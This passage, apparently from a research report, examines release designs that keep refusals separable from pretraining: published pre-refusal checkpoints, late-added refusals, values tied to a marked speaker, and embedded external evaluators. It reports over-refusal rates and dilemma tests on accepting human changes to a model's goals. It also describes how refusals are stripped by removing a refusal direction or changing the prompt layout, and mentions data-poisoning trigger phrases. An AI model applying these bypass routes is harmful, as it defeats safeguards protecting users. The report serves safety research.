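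For open weights, the paired training matters more than steering, because a user can switch steering off. The study doesn't show whether the benefit survives further fine-tuning, and a base model trained on toxic text would be more toxic if released before any treatment. Apart from the GCG test, the study measured toxic language rather than compliance with dangerous requests. Within those limits, the results suggest that a developer who wants a safer assistant has no strong reason to withhold toxic text from the base model, and that including it helps people who build classifiers. They provide no evidence for or against also adding refusals.

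### Shared datasets and restricted models

If one group can generate harmful text and publish it, others may not need a permissive model. Microsoft released the ToxiGen dataset with its prompts and code, and Touvron and colleagues used a classifier trained on ToxiGen to check Llama 2's data for toxicity.

But datasets go out of date. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned models on news, Twitter posts and scientific text from one year and tested them on text from another. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each year of difference lowered the scores by an average of 2.8 points. None of these tasks involved hate speech, but abusive slang changes too, and people who want to evade a filter have a reason to change it. ToxiGen, from 2022, also covers only the 13 groups its makers chose. For some subjects, publishing the examples would be dangerous, because a collection of working instructions for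 a weapon, unlike a collection of insults, would help the people a classifier is supposed to stop.

A dataset cannot replace access to the model when researchers are studying the model itself. AI companies can give their own staff a helpful-only version and let selected outsiders test models before release. In a survey answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the practice to GPT-4. An early checkpoint may have fewer safeguards than the released model, but it is not necessarily helpful-only.

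Another option is to let vetted customers use a less restricted version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two releases of the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version. This suits a hospital laboratory or a security firm, and Anthropic can withdraw access from customers who abuse it. It doesn't help a sociologist who studies hate speech, because the programme doesn't cover that subject. Customers also can't retrain a hosted model's weights from scratch or use it as a base model without safety training.

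In late 2026, companies also began to bring outside evaluators into their offices or internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces access similar to an employee's for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to Sizov's Ukrainian-language report for InternetUA (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company laptops and internal tools. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

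Embedded assessors address the red-teamer's problem better than the other substitutes. They can ask for a version of the model without refusals, watch it during training and question the people who built it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But the assessors examine the host company's models, so they do not supply harmful examples to a moderation firm or a clean base model to a university.

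### Who is left out

These arrangements favour people who already have an established relationship with an AI company. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it got a place in the office. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

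A doctoral student, a small moderation company or a charity that monitors abuse in a minority language is unlikely to get this kind of access. The forum post about refusals also complains that staff at the large companies can use models for safety research in ways that outsiders cannot. The post offers no direct evidence of this, but the difference in access is real, and Anthropic has arrangements meant to narrow it for a few evaluators.

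The main alternative for those who remain outside is to download open weights, either a permissive base model or one of the many uncensored assistants on Hugging Face. The uncensored assistants work for generating harmful text, but they make poor experimental controls because their makers may not have documented how they removed the refusals or what else they changed.

### Repeating the results

Restricted access also makes results harder to check. Sizov reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. OpenAI can redact confidential information from its assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.

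METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on a version of Anthropic's risk report with five passages that the public version leaves out, and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that rests on such evidence, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

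Studies outside the companies also vary in how reproducible they are. Hui and colleagues used private labelled data, so others can try their method but not reproduce their scores. Longpre and colleagues warn that Perspective API can change over time, so the same filter might remove different documents today. The Tsinghua researchers generated their unsafe answers with an open-weight model, so another laboratory can run the same weights years later.

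Even with downloadable weights, an experiment is hard to interpret if the developer has not documented which refusals went into the pretraining data. Two laboratories can get identical results from the same base model and still not know how much of its behaviour came from their own training.

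## Release designs that keep refusals separable

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the refusals were added, along with the finished model. Operators and researchers who want a model without those refusals can use the earlier checkpoint, and everyone else can use the finished model. A developer can also add the refusals near the end of pretraining, or tie the model's values to one labeled speaker that operators can leave out. Attackers get the same choices as everyone else, and honest users can choose well only if they know what went into each version.

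### Three checkpoints from one run

In early 2026, Arcee AI released Trinity Large, a model with about 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token. The company published three checkpoints from the same training run. TrueBase is the model after 10 trillion tokens of training, with no instruction data. Base is the model after 17 trillion tokens, and Preview is a chat version with light post-training. The company later added a reasoning model, *Trinity-Large-Thinking*.

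Arcee AI intends TrueBase for research and for fine-tuning in specialised fields. VentureBeat adds that companies in highly regulated industries could audit the model and install their own rules without inheriting the behaviour of someone else's chatbot.

The design costs the developer little. Training passes through the TrueBase stage anyway, so publishing that checkpoint takes little more than storage and a model card. Arcee AI puts the cost of the whole effort, which produced four models in six months, at $20 million.

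Its weights alone take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and Arcee warns that fine-tuning requires substantial computing and expertise. A doctoral student would do better with Trinity Mini, which has 26 billion parameters. Arcee released an early checkpoint of that model too, according to Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*.

Publishing several checkpoints doesn't protect a company that picks the wrong one. Arcee describes TrueBase and Base as not aligned for safety. Preview may not be a safe default either. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes Preview's post-training as a mixture of instruction data, coding sessions and a short stage of reinforcement learning, and mentions no safety examples. An operator who wants refusals would have to test for them and probably add some.

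### What "no instruction data" leaves in

A base model trained without instruction data may still refuse requests. LLaMA 1 already refused harmful requests in *Base LLMs refuse too*, the 2024 study described earlier. TrueBase's training text is newer and may also contain chatbot replies that people posted online.

It also contains much text written by other models. DatologyAI, which prepared the data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, mostly by rewriting web pages. If all of them went into the 20-trillion-token collection that Arcee drew its training text from, they make up about 40% of it. According to VentureBeat, the rewriting was meant to condense information, not to teach the model to talk like a larger one. But Sirovatka and colleagues report that it included turning pages into questions and answers. Training on many such pages gives a model practice in answering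 questions, even if nobody counts them as instruction data.

Rewriting can also introduce refusals by accident. If the rewriting model declines to rephrase a page about poisons, its refusal may end up in the training data in place of the page. Sirovatka and colleagues don't describe a check for this, so it is unclear whether it happened.

The label is even less reliable for the later checkpoint. The model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, also lists the instruction data as "None". However, Base had been through a training stage for handling long documents, and the technical report lists instruction-style data for that stage, including FLAN, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions. FLAN probably contains few refusals of harmful requests, but a researcher who relied on the card would wrongly conclude that Base had not been trained on instruction data.

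Nobody appears to have published a refusal rate for TrueBase or Base. Arcee's published tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. An outside group could measure refusals by sending both checkpoints a few hundred harmful and harmless requests, using more than one prompt layout. TrueBase was trained without deliberately added instruction data, but it may still refuse requests.

### What users lose with an earlier checkpoint

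TrueBase lacks the last seven trillion tokens of pretraining. It also comes from before annealing, the stage in which the developer gradually reduces how much each batch of text changes the weights. Arcee AI says that annealing typically makes a model better to fine-tune, and recommends Base to most people who want to do so. These are the company's scores for the two checkpoints:

| | TrueBase | Base |
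|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Longest input, in tokens | 8,192 | 512,000 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 48.2% | 65.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 51.6% | 66.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.4% | 91.4% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 81.0% | 88.6% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 81.5% | 80.8% |

The losses are large on mathematics and difficult exam questions, and small or absent on general knowledge and common sense. A moderation firm that needs short abusive posts might hardly notice them. They would be a serious problem for a clinic that wants to set its own content policy but also needs the model to read long patient records.

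Comparing two checkpoints from a single run is a poor way to test what causes refusals. If Base refused more often than TrueBase, the cause could be the instruction-style data, the extra web text, the larger share of mathematics and code late in training, or the annealing.

A developer could avoid both problems by running the final training stage twice from the same checkpoint, once with refusals and once without, keeping everything else the same. Users who don't want refusals would then get a finished model, and researchers would get a matched pair. For a model like Olmo 3, repeating mid-training would require less than 2% more training text. The second version would also need its own long-document stage if the first had one.

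### Adding refusals late

This design works only if refusals can wait until the final stage of training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found that starting the interventions at 20% or 60% of pretraining often worked best with ordinary decoding. A developer who follows that schedule could publish the last checkpoint from before the refusals were introduced, but that model would be only partly pretrained.

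In a run of 600 billion tokens, that checkpoint would have been trained on 120 billion if the refusals started at 20%, and on 360 billion if they started at 60%. The later start is therefore much better for people who want the earlier version. In that study, however, the models were trained only on pages rated safe until the refusals began, so a checkpoint from that phase would have no deliberate refusals but also little exposure to toxic text, which a moderation firm needs its model to recognise. A developer who wants to serve such firms would have to use ordinary web text in the first phase.

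*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested a schedule of this kind with short moral comments instead of refusals. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text for the first 90% of pretraining, about 450 billion tokens, and added the comments only in mid-training. After post-training, it resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's refusals) at least as well as a model trained on the comments from the start. The researchers suggest that training on the comments shortly before post-training strengthens the refusals a model then learns.

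This is encouraging for late placement, although it doesn't show that refusal dialogues would work equally well. The extra stage took about 1,900 GPU-hours, compared with 6,300 for a full pretraining run. Padding used most of that time because the researchers gave each short document its own training window. They expect tighter packing to bring the GPU-hours close to those of an ordinary final stage.

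Early training might still make refusals more durable, which is the main argument for it. Minder and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their finished assistants on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset. The attack success rate on direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. The models trained on the comments from the start had no clear advantage. When they mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the fine-tuning data, the rate returned to about 2% for every model.

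An operator could copy that precaution if the developer published its safety examples. Publishing a few thousand examples might do more to prevent accidental damage of this kind than moving the safety data to an earlier stage of training. But SafeLM kept an advantage after fine-tuning on school mathematics, so it isn't settled which approach better preserves refusals.

Adding refusals late in training also gives attackers a convenient starting point, the checkpoint saved before the refusals were added. The developer could restrict that checkpoint to vetted applicants, but this would work only until one of them passed it on. Publishing it adds little risk if comparable base models without strong refusals are already available, but could add a great deal if the model is much more capable than the public alternatives. In that case, knowledge filtering would be a better safeguard for the most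 dangerous subjects because it protects every checkpoint.

### Values attached to a marked speaker

Minder and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model could learn its values from the start of pretraining. Their method also separates those values from the rest of the text, because the comments all belong to one character, and a special marker introduces that character.

The researchers took 500 billion tokens from the text collection behind Olmo 3 and scored the documents with SafeLM's published harm classifier. They selected every document that scored 3 or more, plus enough randomly chosen lower-scoring documents to match the number of tokens, for a total of about 10% of all documents. They then gave a Qwen 3.5 model the text of each selected document up to a random point and had it write a first-person reflection, guided by a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity,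 harm and honesty. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text.

Suppose the earlier blog post about fake parking fines is one of these documents. Partway through, the marker appears, followed by a remark that the scheme would cheat the neighbours and violate the article on honesty, and then the post continues. The model learns to write the remark when it encounters the marker, but it is never trained to produce the marker. During training, the researchers also kept the model from using the remark to predict the rest of the post, so it learned to continue the post as if the remark were not there.

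In SafeLM's training data, by contrast, many different characters refuse. A novelist might therefore prefer the marked-speaker design, since a villain in ordinary text has no particular reason to share the assistant's values. That design also keeps the harmful documents in the training data, which SafeLM does not, and this should help a moderation model recognise abuse. Minder and colleagues tested neither fiction nor moderation, so these advantages are speculative.

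The values reach the finished assistant through post-training, in a step the researchers call persona binding. They trained the assistant on 300,000 single exchanges, a tenth of which contained safety-related requests. The Qwen model wrote the replies under the same constitution, and the marker came before each one. This taught the assistant to reply as the character from pretraining.

### Jailbreaks, dilemmas and over-refusal

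The main experiment compared five models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. One had ordinary pretraining, and another was trained without the harmful documents. The other three were trained on the reflections from the start, only in mid-training, or in both phases. All then had the same post-training.

The three models trained on reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the other two. The researchers used eight sets of attacks. For most attacks, they counted a success if any of five replies was harmful, which produces higher rates than judging a single reply. The model trained on reflections in both phases had an average attack success rate of 12%. Simple attacks almost never worked on any of the five models. The most effective attack, in which another AI model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded 45% of the time on average.

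Mid-training was not enough to change the models' values. On two-choice moral dilemmas, the model trained on reflections from the start chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the mid-training model. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available to patients. The models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

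This is weaker evidence about behaviour than the jailbreak results. The models were too small to discuss the dilemmas reliably, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two options. They found that only 42.8% of the benchmark's risk labels were clearly correct, and kept only the dilemmas with correct labels. The models ranked in the same order with the original labels. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the advantage over ordinary pretraining was only about two points. The researchers take the increase between the two sizes they tested as a sign that the benefit grows with scale, but they did only one pretraining run for each version.

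Early reflections did not help in every kind of dilemma. The ordinary model did best on dilemmas about accepting human attempts to change an AI's behaviour or goals. This result deserves a follow-up because operators need a model that allows such changes, but the test measured choices in written scenarios, not how hard the models were to retrain.

Over-refusal was similar for all five models. The researchers also measured it for SafeLM, on harmless requests from OR-Bench and XSTest, and their results help to answer a question left open by earlier comparisons:

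| Model, 1.7 billion parameters | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| Models trained on different kinds of reflection | 13.6–17.2% |
| SafeLM with its own assistant training | 33.2% |
| SafeLM's base model with the persona-binding data | 17.3% |

Changing only the assistant training almost halved SafeLM's over-refusal and brought it close to the other models. Most of the excess therefore seems to come from SafeLM's original assistant training, not from the refusals in its pretraining data. Pretraining may still have a smaller effect, since SafeLM's counterpart built on raw data did not get the same assistant training. SafeLM also became easier to attack after the change.

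In another small-scale test, Minder and colleagues replaced the standard reflections with first-person reasons for refusing. The resulting model did better on the dilemmas but was worse at following the constitution and resisting jailbreaks. Adding text about refusing is therefore not always the best way to prepare a model to refuse.

### What an operator receives without the binding step

An operator who downloads the base model and uses its own post-training data gets something close to an ordinary model. Before post-training, the model with early reflections had barely any advantage over the one with ordinary pretraining:

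| Comparison with ordinary pretraining | Base models | After persona binding |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that follow the constitution | 52.1% against 49.3% | 66.7% against 55.2% |
| Risky choices in dilemmas | 2.8 points fewer | 18.2 points fewer |

The researchers worded the questions differently for base models, so only the gaps can be compared across the two columns. The first gap, 2.8 points, could easily be due to chance.

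The benefit did not appear after ordinary post-training, which used the same requests, a tenth of them still about safety, but with the replies from the original datasets. The model trained on reflections in both phases had an ASR of 39% after ordinary post-training, compared with 12% after binding. At 1.7 billion parameters, all five versions had rates between 35% and 44% after ordinary post-training, compared with 14% to 19% after binding.

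This makes early values less likely to protect the customers of a careless operator. A company that fine-tunes the base model on its support tickets, for example, would lose most of the benefit without noticing. But critics of pretrained refusals want roughly this arrangement, because the operator gets a fairly neutral base model and can choose whether to use the character.

How neutral it is remains uncertain, because Minder and colleagues did not report how often the base models refuse direct requests or continue harmful text. A moderation firm would have to test whether the model writes abusive posts as readily as its counterpart with ordinary pretraining. That would be easy, since the researchers have released both models, along with their data, code and pretraining checkpoints.

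An operator who likes most of the constitution but wants to drop one article can't fully remove it from a model with early reflections by leaving it out of post-training. In one experiment, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article. Averaged over five articles, the model with early reflections still cited the missing article about a fifth as often as it did after the full training, while the model with ordinary pretraining never cited it. Nobody has tested how well an operator could replace an article with a contrary one.

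### Refusals come off more easily than values

Removing the refusal direction from the finished assistants' weights made all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks, and so did replacing the usual prompt layout with plain speaker labels and a few sample questions. The models trained on reflections lost the most refusals. They may represent harmful requests more distinctly, which would make those representations easier to find and remove.

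The failure caused by the change of layout is more worrying because it can happen by accident. If an operator's software used its own speaker labels, the assistant would comply with requests it refused in the developer's tests. The models with early reflections kept their lead on the dilemmas and the constitution after both changes.

Operators can also adjust the refusals in post-training. Raising the share of safety examples from 0% to 5% greatly improved resistance to jailbreaks, but raising it further, to 60%, added little. The share had hardly any effect on responses to the dilemmas. So this design keeps refusals separable, but it leaves a milder set of preferences that the operator did not choose and may find harder to change.

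The method takes a lot of compute for a small developer. Writing the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model. Training a larger model on the same documents would take much more compute, but writing the reflections would take the same amount, and other developers can reuse the published ones.

Reusing the data has its own risks. The researchers added facts about the character's identity to about a tenth of the reflections, for an experiment they later abandoned. The character is named Cato in the post-training data. They also left in 60,000 artificial documents, some with trigger phrases meant for data-poisoning experiments. They disclose all this, but a developer who copied the data without reading the appendix could train an assistant that calls itself Cato.

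### What a developer would have to disclose

Users can choose between checkpoints only if they know which refusals each one was trained on and how it behaves. The releases discussed so far provide different parts of this information:

| Release | Relevant training data | Stage and amount | Refusal rate of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | Refusal dialogues, published | From the start of pretraining | Developers report harmful continuations instead |
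| Olmo 3 | Conversations and reasoning traces, published | Mid-training, with percentages | 56.3% on XSTest, from outside researchers |
| Trinity TrueBase | No instruction data, according to the model card | None declared | No published figure |
| Trinity Base | None according to the card, some according to the technical report | Long-document stage, no percentage | No published figure |
| Synthetic Persona Pretraining | Reflections, published | All stages, with token counts | No published figure |

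None of these developers gives a full account of refusals in one place. Olmo 3's percentages, for example, describe conversations and reasoning traces, and a user who wants to know how many of them contain refusals has to search the data, which is possible because the data is open. Publishing a checkpoint after each training stage also lets outsiders see where the behaviour changes. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* used OLMo's checkpoints to find that a direction controlling refusals was present after the first stage of post-training.

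A single percentage can also be misleading. The reflections made up 0.55% of the tokens in Minder and colleagues' training text but appeared in about 10% of the documents. Mid-training repeated those documents but trained the model to predict only the reflections. Developers who add refusals in a similar way should report the share of tokens, the share of documents and which parts the model was trained to predict.

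The refusal rate needs similar care, since it can depend heavily on the prompt layout, as it did for Pythia. A useful entry on a model card could be quite short. The figures here are invented:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Refusals added on purpose | Dialogues from RefuseWeb, with a link to the exact version |
| Stage and amount | Last 10% of pretraining; 0.4% of all tokens, 3% of all documents |
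| Text written by other models | 40% of tokens; stock refusals removed with a phrase list |
| Harmful requests refused, plain labels | 110 of 500 |
| Harmful requests refused, polite assistant described | 355 of 500 |
| Harmless requests refused, same two layouts | 5 and 30 of 500 |
| Last checkpoint before the refusals | Available for download |

A moderation firm could tell from this entry that it should take the earlier checkpoint, or at least avoid describing a polite assistant in its prompts. The operator of a children's tutor would learn that even with the more cautious layout, the model does not refuse 145 of 500 harmful requests, so the product needs more safety training or a guard classifier. The developer would have to run 2,000 short prompts and have someone check the replies, which costs very little compared with pretraining.

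The model card may not reach companies that receive the model under another name or inside another product. If the developer also publishes the test requests, prompt layouts and scoring rules, these companies can rerun the tests to see what their copy now refuses.
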